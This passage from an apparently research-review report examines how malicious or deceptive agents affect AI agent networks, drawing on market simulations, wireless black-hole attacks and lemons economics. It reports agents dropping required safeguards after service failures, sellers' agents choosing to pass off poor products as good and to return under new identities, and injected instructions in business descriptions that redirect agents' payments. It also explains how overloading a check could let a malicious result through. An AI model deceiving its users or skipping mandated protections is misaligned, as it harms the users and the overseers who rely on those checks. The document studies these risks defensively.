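In the layered chain, the best fit for *β* was 0.92, so agents nearly always accepted what their predecessor gave them. Among equals, *β* was only 0.37, but each agent received the claim from several others, and the claim still reached 98 percent of them. Across all four arrangements, it ultimately reached between 82 and 100 percent of agents.

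The fitted values of *δ* were between 0 and 0.025, which means that agents rarely abandoned the claim once they had adopted it. At 0.025, an agent that never heard the claim again would have an even chance of dropping it within about 27 rounds. This estimate is rough because the curves mostly show the claim spreading and contain little information about how it fades.

An error saved in long-term memory can affect later tasks. If the contract planner saves agent B's summary in the customer's file, it may reuse the false statement when the contract comes up for renewal. This can happen even if agent B takes no part in the renewal, and removing agent B from the registry would not delete the saved summary. Zhang and colleagues saw a related effect in SUA-Arena, where stored claims kept diverting tasks after the attacks had ended.

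The errors can also accumulate. Suppose that 28 percent of five-hop tasks end in a wrong answer, as in the example without a check, and that the planner saves every answer. A later task that relies on three saved answers would use at least one wrong answer about 63 percent of the time, even if every agent working on it is honest. If the file doesn't record which agent supplied each statement, nobody can find the other entries that came from agent B.

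### Recovery by a less safe route

When one step fails, agents often look for another way to finish the task, such as retrying the step, choosing a different tool or making a new plan. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) examines whether agents keep the original safeguards when they do this.

Researchers tested seven language models on 12 kinds of task that involved changing files, uploading files or querying databases. Each task required a protective step, such as backing up before a change or scanning a file before an upload. They then made some services fail temporarily, without altering the agent's instructions or tool descriptions.

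When the protective service failed, the agent dropped the protection afterward in 41 of 249 runs, or 16.5 percent. When failures occurred at random points, it did so in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so someone checking only the results would have seen a normal upload or a correct database answer.

Even when nothing had failed, about a third of the runs lacked the required protection because some agents skipped the step from the start. GPT-4.1 mini skipped it in 25 of the 36 runs in which its protective service was due to fail, while DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs.

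Telling the agent about the problem did not reliably fix it. In a further experiment with four of the models, Ma and colleagues gave some agents signed evidence that the protective step had not succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent received valid negative feedback and still went ahead with unprotected operations. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did much worse after repeated failures. It dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs after one planned failure, and in 20 of 36 when the researchers planned three.

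These were single agents with tools rather than chains, and several of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to a current service network. The mechanism could still matter in one, because an orchestrator's check on its providers is also a protective step that can fail. If the orchestrator in the five-hop example skipped an unavailable check, its success rate would fall from 84 percent back to 72 percent. An attacker who can overload the checking service would not have to deceive the orchestrator about the check, and could time the overload for when a malicious provider is about to return its result.

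## How a few malicious agents affect a whole network

Network reliability is the success rate over all users' tasks. A malicious agent can harm only the tasks that reach it, directly or through another agent's output, so its effect on the network's reliability depends on how many tasks reach it.

### Share of agents and share of traffic

Suppose 100 agents offer to summarize contracts and one of them is malicious. If orchestrators choose at random, the malicious agent gets 1 percent of the tasks. If its description leads orchestrators to choose it more often, it could get 60 percent.

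Let *T* be the traffic share of malicious agents, *r<sub>h</sub>* the success rate of tasks that honest agents handle, and *r<sub>m</sub>* the success rate of tasks that malicious agents handle. Network reliability, *R*, is then

*R* = (1 − *T*) *r<sub>h</sub>* + *T* *r<sub>m</sub>*

If honest agents succeed 95 percent of the time and the malicious one 10 percent, *R* is 94 percent under random choice and 44 percent when the malicious agent is chosen 60 percent of the time. The number of malicious agents affects *R* only through *T*, and how orchestrators find candidates can matter far more.

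In tool contests run by Sneh and colleagues, DeepSeek chose the tool with the revised description for 82 percent of requests against four equally good rivals, making it about 18 times as likely to choose that tool as any one of the others. The table applies that advantage to the 100 contract agents, assuming that it stays the same against any number of rivals.

| How the orchestrator chooses | Traffic share of the one malicious agent |
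|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 1% |
| By description, from a random shortlist of five | 4% |
| By description, from all 100 | 16% |
| By description, from a shortlist of five that always includes the malicious agent | 82% |

The descriptions in the last three rows are equally persuasive, but the search that comes before the choice differs. An attacker who can influence a registry's search results therefore gains much more than one who can only write an appealing card.

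A network-wide average can also hide a severe failure in one type of task. If contract summaries make up 2 percent of a network's tasks and their success rate falls from 95 to 44 percent, the reliability of the whole network drops by only about one percentage point, but users who need contract summaries get a bad result more often than a good one.

### Why the two-thirds rule does not help

A component of a distributed system has a Byzantine fault when it behaves arbitrarily, as a malicious member might by sending different false messages to different partners. In 1982 work that Mittal cites, Leslie Lamport and colleagues showed that a group exchanging unsigned messages can agree despite such faults only if more than two thirds of its members are honest.

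A simplified case shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose *n* computers perform the same calculation and up to *f* of them are malicious. A client cannot wait for all *n* replies, because the malicious computers may never answer, so it must act on *n* − *f* replies. Up to *f* of those may be false, which leaves at least *n* − 2*f* honest ones. The honest replies are sure to outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, which means *n* > 3*f*.

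By this rule, a group of 100 can tolerate 33 malicious members, but only if the honest members do the same work and can outvote the malicious ones. The contract planner hires one agent to summarize the clauses, and the other 99 never see the contract. If the hired agent is malicious, the number of honest agents in the registry makes no difference.

The planner could hire several agents for the same job and treat their answers as votes. Under the rule above, it would need four agents to protect against one malicious agent. Even then, two correct summaries will rarely match word for word, so someone has to judge whether they agree. Mittal points out that honest agents may also make the same mistake. He adds that the Byzantine model sorts agents into honest and faulty, whereas a planner needs to know how likely a given answer is to be right.

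Voting can even make results less reliable if one operator lists many agents. Suppose a planner selects three agents independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of belonging to the same malicious operator. That operator then controls a majority about 65 percent of the time, so hiring one agent would be slightly safer and cost less.

### A test with up to 40 percent malicious agents

In *AEP*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how losses change as the share of malicious agents grows. They designed the Agent Exchange Protocol (AEP), which needs no central registry. Each agent keeps its own table of other agents, built from public descriptions that agents pass to one another. It also collects signed records of past exchanges and calculates trust and quality scores from them. When it needs help, it excludes agents that it has blacklisted or that fall below a minimum trust score, then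 ranks the rest by how well their descriptions fit the task, adjusted for quality.

The researchers compared AEP with two simpler arrangements. In one, agents used A2A to send requests to neighbors they already knew. In the other, called broadcast, each agent sent its requests to every agent it knew and could reach. Agents in a medium-sized network worked on programming problems. Malicious agents behaved normally until they were contacted, then returned plausible but false claims or corrupted intermediate results.

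The table gives the normalized task-score drop, the fraction of the attack-free score lost to the attack. A value of 1.000 means the score fell to zero. The last two columns give the share of contacts that involved a malicious agent, early and late in the test.

| Arrangement | Drop, 10% malicious | Drop, 40% malicious | Malicious contacts, 10% malicious | Malicious contacts, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
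| A2A | 0.017 | 1.000 | 33% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| A2A with a content filter | 0.357 | 0.500 | 33% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| Broadcast | 0.000 | 0.350 | 13% → 13% | 40% → 40% |
| Broadcast with a content filter | 0.000 | 0.300 | 13% → 13% | 40% → 40% |
| AEP | 0.000 | 0.035 | 17% → 0% | 50% → 0% |

Under broadcast, malicious agents received roughly their proportional share of contacts, as expected when every request goes to every agent. Under A2A, they received a third of contacts whether they made up 10 or 40 percent of the network, yet the drop was 0.017 in one case and total in the other. Traffic share evidently doesn't fully explain the drop either. A malicious agent does more harm if it handles a step that every task needs, and one bad reply can cause a task that requires several contacts to fail.

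AEP agents initially contacted malicious agents disproportionately often, but later stopped contacting them. When 40 percent of agents were malicious, AEP's score fell by only 3.5 percent.

These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The main tests used only six ordinary tasks per run. The contact rates in the robustness test are all simple fractions, such as 1/3, 2/15 and 1/6, which suggests that they also come from few contacts. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers were testing their own protocol.

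The results with the content filter give a rough idea of how noisy the test is. The filter was a small model that flags unsafe text, tuned to reject no more than 1 percent of harmless messages in a calibration set. It had little to find in this test because the false results contained no suspicious instructions. Yet with the filter added, A2A's loss rose from 0.017 to 0.357 with 10 percent malicious agents and halved with 40 percent. The filter may have blocked some useful messages, but large changes in both directions look more like chance. If chance can move a result by 0.3 or more, the gap of 0.315 between AEP and broadcast at 40 percent is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap of 0.965 between AEP and plain A2A is much harder to attribute to chance.

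A2A leaves the choice of provider to the client, so an A2A client could keep the same kind of records as an AEP agent. The constant contact rate therefore shouldn't be attributed to the A2A standard. The test mostly compares agents that learn from bad experiences with agents that don't.

In another of the team's tests, adding honest agents did little to reduce leaks of private data. Wang and colleagues placed two malicious agents in networks of 4, 16 and 64 honest ones, so the malicious share fell from 33 to 11 to 3 percent. Under A2A, the share of protected private items that leaked during programming tasks fell only from 38 to 36 to 32 percent. This may be partly because an agent seeking private data can send requests itself instead of waiting for someone to hire it.

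### What dishonest sellers cost buyers in simulated markets

Simulated markets give a better idea of what users lose, because every purchase has a price and a value. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. A purchase has value only if it meets all the customer's requirements.

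In one set of tests, some businesses' descriptions included fake credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about rivals, or instructions to the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, descriptions containing instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Depending on the customers' model, a single dishonest seller could receive almost none or almost all of the traffic in the same market. The tests counted payments but did not measure how much worse off the customers were.

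All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model in one setting, chose the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A bad provider could therefore win a large share of traffic just by replying quickly. Without deception, this would be an honest misroute rather than a diversion, but the user would get the same poor service.

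When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. The test included no dishonest sellers, and newer models may handle long lists better. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that having many honest agents in a catalog will reduce the harm from a few malicious ones.

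A later experiment found the opposite relation between agent share and traffic share. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine seller identities and used them to advertise poor cars as better ones. When an identity's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

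The deceiver earned less than 5 percent of the market's revenue when it controlled three of the twelve seller identities. When it controlled nine, or 75 percent, it earned 10 to 17 percent, depending on which of three recent models did the buying. The buyers were suspicious enough to keep its share of sales far below its share of sellers.

That suspicion also reduced trading, from about ten bids per round with three false identities to about six with nine, as buyers increasingly declined to buy anything. Revenue shares do not account for these lost purchases, which hurt honest sellers and their would-be customers.

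Revenue also understates what deceived buyers lose. In this market, a poor car is worth $5,000 and a mint one $50,000. A buyer who pays $42,500 for a mint car gains $7,500, but one who pays the same for a poor car loses $37,500, which cancels the gains from five good purchases. When the deceiver had six false identities and the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, the buyers as a group lost heavily. Telling them to compare each car's price, description and seller rating brought them close to breaking even and cut the deceiver's revenue share by about 30 percent.

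Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Honest sellers kept near-perfect ratings while the ratings of false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use this difference consistently.

In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance which sellers were dishonest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the sellers' agents. Each agent chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, without being told to cheat. An honest high-quality sale earned the seller $4, while a low-quality product advertised as high quality earned $6 and cost the buyer $4.

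When only ratings discouraged cheating, an average of 46 out of 357 purchases per run (about 13 percent) were counterfeit. When asked about their plans, all the sellers indicated that they intended to exploit the end of the market, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63 percent showed an intention to return under a new identity to escape a bad record. The share of malicious agents in a network may therefore not be fixed, since ordinary providers can turn dishonest when the rules reward it.

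In a version of the market where sellers could stake money on their claims, counterfeit purchases fell to 14 per run and total buyer utility rose from $776 to $1,485. As in the used-car market, the direct losses from fraud were only part of the harm. At $4 each, the 32 avoided frauds account for only about $127 of the $709 gain. Most of the rest probably came from more sound purchases, because sellers made more high-quality products and buyers bought more.

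The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, for every buyer and seller and ran each condition five times. Buyer utility under ratings alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of $259.

### Black holes in wireless networks

Networks in which members advertise their own usefulness existed long before AI agents. In an ad hoc wireless network, devices such as radios or sensors pass on one another's data without a central router. Under a common protocol called AODV, a device that needs to reach a distant one sends a route request to its neighbors. The request spreads until a device replies with a route. If the sender receives several routes, it chooses the most recent, or the shortest if they are equally recent. A black hole is a malicious device that falsely advertises a recent, short route and discards the data it attracts.

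Esmaili, Khalili Shoja and Gharaee simulated a network of 46 devices in *Performance Analysis of AODV under Black Hole Attack* (2011). One black hole lowered the share of data packets that arrived from 86 percent to 35 percent. With two, three and four black holes, the share was 34, 29 and 22 percent.

One malicious device, about 2 percent of the network, caused the loss of almost 60 percent of the packets that would otherwise have arrived. Losses did not rise in proportion to the number of attackers. The next three together did far less additional damage than the first, presumably because the first had already captured most of the traffic.

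The simulation had only one sender and one receiver, so it measured the effect on one user's data rather than on a whole network's. Results also vary with the setup. In *Security Measures for Black Hole Attack in MANET* (2012), delivery fell from 100 to 82 percent at one speed of movement. *An Efficient Dynamic Solution for the Detection and Prevention of Black Hole Attack in VANETs* reports average delivery of 20 percent for unprotected AODV in a simulated vehicle network, although packet collisions also contributed to the losses as the network grew. These studies support the idea that a few false advertisements can capture a lot of traffic, but they do not give a percentage for agent networks.

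The comparison with black holes fails most clearly on detection. Neighbors can quickly identify a black hole by monitoring what it does with their data, according to *A systematic review of routing attacks detection in wireless sensor networks*. An agent that returns a confident but wrong contract summary has still delivered a result, and neighboring agents cannot see that it is false. A closer parallel is the selective attack described in *A Mechanism for Detection of Cooperative Black Hole Attack* (Sen, Koilakonda and Ukil, 2011), in which a device drops or alters data from some senders and treats everyone else's normally.

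The problem of collusion carries over better to agent networks. One early defense was to ask the next device on a claimed route to confirm that the route existed. Sen and colleagues explain that a black hole can defeat this check by naming an accomplice as the next device. Their remedy is to keep questioning devices along the route until reaching one that the sender has used successfully before. A planner that asks for references faces the same problem if one operator runs both the agent and its referees.

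Attacks on language-model agents are also less certain to work than attacks on AODV, but they can reach more targets. AODV follows a fixed rule, so the best false claim always beats an honest one, whereas the same false claim may affect one language model's choice and not another's, and sometimes it fails. A malicious radio can attract traffic only from devices that its messages can reach, a limit that doesn't apply to an Agent Card in a public registry.

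### The case for large-scale failure

A malicious agent could cause large-scale failure if many orchestrators search the same registry and choose agents with the same few language models, because one deceptive description could then win tasks from all of them. Some of those tasks could support critical services, and the failures could continue for a long time before anyone notices.

If a network handles *n* tasks a day and an attack lasts *t* days, the number of additional failures is

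*n* × *t* × *T* × (*r<sub>h</sub>* − *r<sub>m</sub>*)

In a network that handles 10,000 contract summaries a day, with the success rates from the earlier example, a malicious agent that receives 1 percent of the traffic causes 85 additional failures if someone removes it after a day. The same agent causes 153,000 if it receives 60 percent of the traffic and stays for 30 days. These quantities multiply, so a low value for any one of them keeps the total down.

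Shared registries would raise *T*, because a single entry could compete for every orchestrator's tasks. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, but there is little evidence of its scale. Mittal says that public directories of agents and tools are multiplying, but gives no count. The census by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found only 310 public Agent Cards. Neither source measures how many orchestrators rely on any one registry. A company that hires only from its own list of approved providers would not be exposed to a stranger's card, but it would still be exposed to an intruder who takes over an approved provider.

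The evidence on shared models is better, but mixed. A description that sways one orchestrator will probably sway others that use the same model in a similar way. Different models also share some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues refined a malicious tool description against Llama and used it successfully against GPT-4o, and every model in *Magentic Marketplace* favored the first offer. But many tactics do not transfer well. Zhang and colleagues tested an unsupported claim to a wider role, which worked in 83 percent of tasks with GPT-5.6-Sol but only 1 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

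A network divided equally between those two models would have an average rate of 42 percent. Mixing models therefore doesn't make a network safer on average than its members. It prevents one tactic from reaching a rate of 83 percent across the whole network, but it also rules out a network-wide rate of 1 percent. Estimating the real risk would require knowing which models make the routing decisions in deployed systems, and the experiments don't provide that information.

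The premise about critical services has the least support. A2ASecBench includes healthcare and finance, but only as simulations. A2A's backers give the most detail about phone assistants that start messages and calls between named partners, which is very different from a hospital or power company hiring unknown providers from an open registry. Operators of critical services may also have stronger reasons to approve their providers in advance. A serious failure is conceivable if they stop doing so, but that is a forecast about future deployment.

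The premise that detection is slow has the best support. In the test by Wang and colleagues, plain A2A agents kept contacting malicious agents at the same rate throughout. Attackers can also survive a rating system by replacing their identities, as the used-car market showed. Under AEP the contact rate fell, which is evidence that agents can learn to avoid bad partners, but the malicious agents in that case used one fixed kind of attack.

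Heavy damage tends to be detected sooner. A rise in the failure rate from 5 to 56 percent, as in the contract example, would stand out within about a dozen tasks, or less than two minutes in a network that handles 10,000 tasks a day. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to spoil a smaller share of the work. But this limits the damage only if someone promptly finds out which results were wrong. Users might not discover a false statement about who indemnifies whom until a dispute arises, perhaps years after the agent that wrote it has left the registry.

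## Whether unverified claims drive out reliable agents

The formula for network reliability, *R*, assumes that the success rate of honest agents stays the same however many deceptive agents join, but economists have reason to doubt this. If orchestrators cannot tell good agents from bad ones, an operator who pays for reliability may earn no more than one who doesn't, and may eventually cut costs or leave. Deception would then also harm tasks that never reach a deceptive agent.

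### Akerlof's used cars

The argument goes back to Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows whether it is a lemon, but a buyer does not. Good and bad used cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. This lowers the average quality and then the price, which drives out the next-best cars.

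In Akerlof's example, quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. At a price *p*, however, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

No buyer in this example is cheated, yet the entire gain from trade disappears. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose to cheats.

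### The same argument for agents

Mittal applies this reasoning to agents' descriptions of themselves. His model has four main premises:

1. Orchestrators see what a provider claims but not how reliable it is.
2. Claims cost nothing, and nobody verifies them.
3. Reliability costs money to build.
4. Providers that orchestrators believe to be more reliable earn more, through extra tasks or higher fees.

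He also assumes that providers know their own reliability and maximize profit, and that orchestrators draw correct conclusions from what they see. A share *λ* of providers are the high type, with reliability *r<sub>H</sub>*, and the rest are the low type, with reliability *r<sub>L</sub>*. A provider earns *B*(*ρ*) when orchestrators believe its reliability is *ρ*.

The proof that claims cannot separate the two types works by contradiction. Suppose orchestrators trust agents that advertise "lawyer-grade summaries" more than agents that advertise "fast summaries". Any provider using the second phrase could switch to the first for free and earn more, so the situation is not stable. In equilibrium, every claim must lead to the same belief, which is the average reliability of all providers:

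*ρ*<sub>pool</sub> = *λ* *r<sub>H</sub>* + (1 − *λ*) *r<sub>L</sub>*

Now suppose each operator can pay an amount *κ* to become reliable. One operator's choice barely changes the average, so it earns *B*(*ρ*<sub>pool</sub>) either way and is worse off by *κ* if it pays. No operator invests, and reliability falls to *r<sub>L</sub>*. The payoffs in the simulated market of Lei and colleagues have this structure. Sellers earn the most by passing off a poor product as a good one, but if buyers could see quality, a good product would earn the seller $3 more than a poor one.

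Reliable operators may also leave instead of cutting costs. In Mittal's model, they leave when *B*(*ρ*<sub>pool</sub>) is less than they could earn elsewhere. Malicious agents could damage the honest part of a network this way. Suppose that *B*(*ρ*) equals *ρ*, that reliable agents have a reliability of 0.92 and weak agents 0.55, and that a reliable operator could earn 0.70 elsewhere. With 50 reliable and 50 weak agents, the average is 0.735 and everyone stays. If a malicious operator then lists 25 more weak agents, a fifth of the new total, the average falls to 0.698. All 50 reliable agents leave, and every remaining agent has a reliability of 0.55.

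Two types of provider make the exit a single step. With many grades of quality, it can cascade as it does with cars.

### When honest claims can hold

The collapse depends on false claims being as cheap as true ones. Mittal therefore adds a test that gives providers a credential. A reliable provider pays *c<sub>H</sub>* to obtain it, and a weak provider pays an extra amount *c* to fake its way through. The gain from being taken for a reliable provider is *g* = *B*(*r<sub>H</sub>*) − *B*(*r<sub>L</sub>*). The credential separates the types under two conditions:

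*c<sub>H</sub>* ≤ *g*  and  *c<sub>H</sub>* + *c* > *g*

The first condition makes the credential worth its cost to a reliable provider, and the second makes it too expensive for a weak one. If the test costs reliable providers nothing, the two conditions reduce to *c* > *g*. If *g* is 0.37 and reliable providers pay 0.05, faking must cost at least 0.32 more than that. Making a test harder does not help if it also raises *c<sub>H</sub>* above *g*, because reliable providers will then skip it too. Operators invest in reliability when *κ* is no more than *g* − *c<sub>H</sub>*.

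These conditions allow an honest market but do not guarantee it. If orchestrators ignored the credential, no provider would have a reason to obtain it. Mittal sets this outcome aside with a standard argument from game theory. Only a reliable provider could profit from the credential, so a rational orchestrator should conclude that any provider who holds it is reliable.

Part of *c* can come from lost future business. Let *p* be the chance per period that someone catches an overclaiming provider, and *δ* the value that the provider places on next period's income relative to this period's. Mittal puts the expected loss at roughly

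*δ* *p* *g* / (1 − *δ*)

This exceeds *g* when *p* is greater than (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. The detection chance *p* must therefore be above about 1 percent per period for a patient provider with *δ* = 0.99, and above about 11 percent for one with *δ* = 0.9. An operator has little future income to lose if it plans to abandon its identity soon, and *p* stays low when errors take years to surface.

### A simulation with stipulated numbers

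Mittal illustrates the theory with a small simulation. Each provider has its own cost of investing and repeatedly switches to whichever choice currently pays best. The reliabilities are 0.55 and 0.92, so *g* is 0.37, and half of the providers start out reliable. The results are averages over 24 random runs.

| Outcome | Unverified claims | Credential with *c* = 1.5*g* |
|---|---|---|
| Providers that invest in reliability | Close to none | 58% |
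| Reliability that callers obtain | 0.55 | About 0.92 |
| Success over a five-hop chain | About 5% | Above 80% |

The unverified market collapses within a few rounds. When Mittal varied *c*, the share of providers that overclaimed fell from a majority to almost none as *c* passed *g*.

The simulation contains no language models, and Mittal states that its magnitudes are not evidence about real systems. The 58 percent is the share of providers whose assigned investment cost was below *g* − *c<sub>H</sub>*. Doubling *c* would not change this share, but different assigned costs could produce almost any share. Callers still obtain a reliability of about 0.92 because they can recognize and hire the reliable providers.

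The five-hop figures also exaggerate the benefit of the credential, because the market with credentials also checks for errors at each hop and catches half of them. Without that check, chains in the market with credentials would succeed 66 percent of the time. With it, chains in the unverified market would succeed 28 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

### Whether callers learn from results

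The first premise is the easiest to dispute, because a planner that hires the same summarizer every week and learns which summaries were wrong can estimate the summarizer's reliability without its card. In the market run by Lei and colleagues, most purchases matched what the seller had advertised even though cheating paid more, which suggests that even imperfect ratings can prevent a collapse.

Learning worked less well in a market for expert services, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as in contract review. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) set up such a market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer had either a small problem or a big one. The seller could apply a cheap treatment that solved only small problems or an expensive one that solved both kinds, and could charge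 the higher price in either case.

When agents met only once and no rules constrained the sellers, the market broke down much as Akerlof predicts. Sellers with no special instructions always intended to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price, and buyers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers entered, but the sellers kept cheating. Buyers looked mainly at the price and ignored what each seller stood to gain from cheating.

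Letting buyers recognize individual sellers had no consistent effect. The table shows the four buyers' combined earnings over 16 rounds. They would have earned $102 by staying out.

| Instructions to sellers | Buyers cannot recognize sellers | Buyers can recognize sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| No stated goal | $103 | $184 |

In the worst case, buyers kept hiring sellers they could identify even though they earned less than they would have by staying out. These buyers did not leave, contrary to the lemons argument, but quality stayed low, as the argument implies. This evidence comes from only 15 markets per condition, with one model playing every role.

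People also adjust too little. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 participants 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The systems changed every round, so participants could learn how common poor systems were but not which ones to avoid.

Without information about quality, participants picked poor systems about as often as chance would predict, and their estimates of how many poor systems there were did not significantly improve. They delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Labels that showed each system's accuracy, but not every factor in its quality, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but did not significantly improve earnings when poor systems were most common.

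### Checkable tasks, brands and other motives

Where operators can easily prove their quality, the lemons process can work in reverse. The best provider publishes its proof, so orchestrators lower their opinion of everyone who stays silent. The best of the silent providers then gains by publishing, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Erlei and colleagues note that this process often stops early in practice because sellers select favorable evidence or hide the rest. Disclosure should still work better for currency conversion, where anyone can look up the rate, than for legal summaries. One registry could therefore contain a healthy market for some tasks and a market for lemons for others.

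Akerlof lists institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brands, chains and professional licenses. He observes that American chain restaurants tend to be on highways between cities, where customers are rarely local. An orchestrator hiring an unfamiliar agent is in a similar position, and can likewise rely on a known company behind the agent. A brand also lets customers retaliate by avoiding the company's other products. But a brand protects an orchestrator only if the orchestrator can tell the real provider from an impersonator. Akerlof also warns that such institutions can concentrate power.

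Contracts can make the provider liable for bad work. When Erlei and Meub required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, all buyers entered the market, even in one-off encounters. Sellers still overcharged, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. Erlei and Meub enforced the rule perfectly in their experiment, but they point out that fraud and negligence by real experts are often impossible to prove.

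Operators may also want good results for reasons other than profit, or because they use the same agent in their own business. Erlei and Meub told some sellers to care about fairness or about the combined payoff of buyer and seller. Both instructions nearly stopped sellers from giving the cheap treatment to buyers with big problems, and both increased honesty more than making sellers recognizable did. But sellers who maximized the combined payoff charged so little that they lost $60 over 16 rounds. An operator with such motives would need another source of income to stay in business.

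The assumption that providers know their own reliability fits poorly with Mittal's description of overclaiming as a sincere mistake. Akerlof shows that trade proceeds normally if buyers and sellers are equally uncertain about each car's quality. Operators who don't know that their agents are unusually good have no special reason to leave. They still have little reason to pay for improvements that orchestrators cannot see, so sincere overclaiming weakens the argument about investment less than the argument about exit. A higher *c* would not deter an operator who sincerely expects to pass the test, although the test could still expose the weak agent.

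### Whether good sellers leave real markets

Freelancer.com provides a direct test of what happens when self-descriptions become easy to write. Workers on the platform apply for jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that well-tailored proposals once predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Employers valued a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored as much as a $26 lower price, on bids of $30 to $250. After language models made tailoring almost effortless, it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

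To isolate the effect of losing this information, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to the earlier data and simulated the market without written proposals. As the lemons argument predicts, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. But the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because less able workers tended to charge less. The simulation took each worker's ability as given, so it could not show whether good workers would eventually leave or stop improving their skills.

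Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analyzed 5.8 million bids placed on Freelancer.com in 2023. After the platform introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between the tailoring of bids and replies from employers fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and replies rose by 22 percent. They detected no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages, but call this result preliminary because their data end five months after the launch.

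The employers could turn to workers' reputations, an option that Mittal's model of unverified claims leaves out. But reputation may be a poor substitute for the proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation may also favor established workers over newcomers. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI agents, which may get fewer chances to gain experience if clients cannot judge their quality. Counts of sellers who left would not include good agents that never win a first task.

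Claims can still have value when they are easy to write. *Labor market signals* (2026) also finds that language models make cover letters less informative, but recruiters who learn that applicants use these models place more value on good letters written by people. In an interview for Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, economist Bo Cowgill argues that generative AI can hide differences in skill under some conditions and make them clearer under others.

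On eBay, where buyers can see ratings, the sellers who leave tend to be the bad ones. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 percent into a decline of 8 percent, and that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to quit. But their 2004 working paper of the same title raises the possibility that sellers with bad records return under new names.

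When buyers' ratings on eBay became less biased, buyers grew more satisfied but sellers did not leave at a higher rate. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) conclude in *Market transparency, adverse selection, and moral hazard* that sellers preferred improving their behavior to leaving, which fits the idea that poor information had let them put in less effort. If agent operators respond the same way, unverified claims would first reduce spending on testing and better models, and a count of agents in a registry would not show the decline.

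Claims on both platforms are at least partly verified, so neither platform can show how far quality would fall without any ratings. To measure such a decline among agents, researchers would need to follow the same providers over time, but the census by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues counted public Agent Cards only once. Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's example, a reliable operator can also keep its agent out of open registries and sell the service to named partners under contract. The small number of public cards is consistent with good operators doing this, but also with a market that has barely begun.

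## Which safeguards restore reliability

Screening agents before hiring them mainly reduces how many tasks malicious agents divert (the diversion rate, *d*). Duplicating work limits the harm from each diverted task, and records of past conduct shorten the time a malicious agent stays in use. The total damage is the product of these three quantities, so halving any two of them removes three quarters of it.

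### Signatures and trusted registries

A provider signs an Agent Card with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that this provider published the text and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures help against impersonation, provided the orchestrator knows which key belongs to the provider it wants. They can also expose an intruder who replaces the card on a provider's website without obtaining the signing key. They don't protect against a provider that signs a false description of its own agent.

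A registry can link a key to a provider. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the registry verifies an operator's web domain, then issues a name that adds its own domain to the end, so abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. It ties the name to the operator's key and the agent's software version, and a log records the registration and any later changes. An orchestrator can check only the certificates, also compare them with the log, or do both and verify the domain's own records. If a registry proves malicious, the central root broadcasts a notice revoking its trusted status.

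Zhang and colleagues did not test this registry design against attackers, and it establishes only an agent's identity, not its performance. That is a serious limitation if the registry is the only safeguard, but other safeguards also need stable identities, because a network must be able to identify an agent to ban it or keep a record of its results. The logged version number would also reveal a change of model, if the operator reported it.

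### Filters that read the card first

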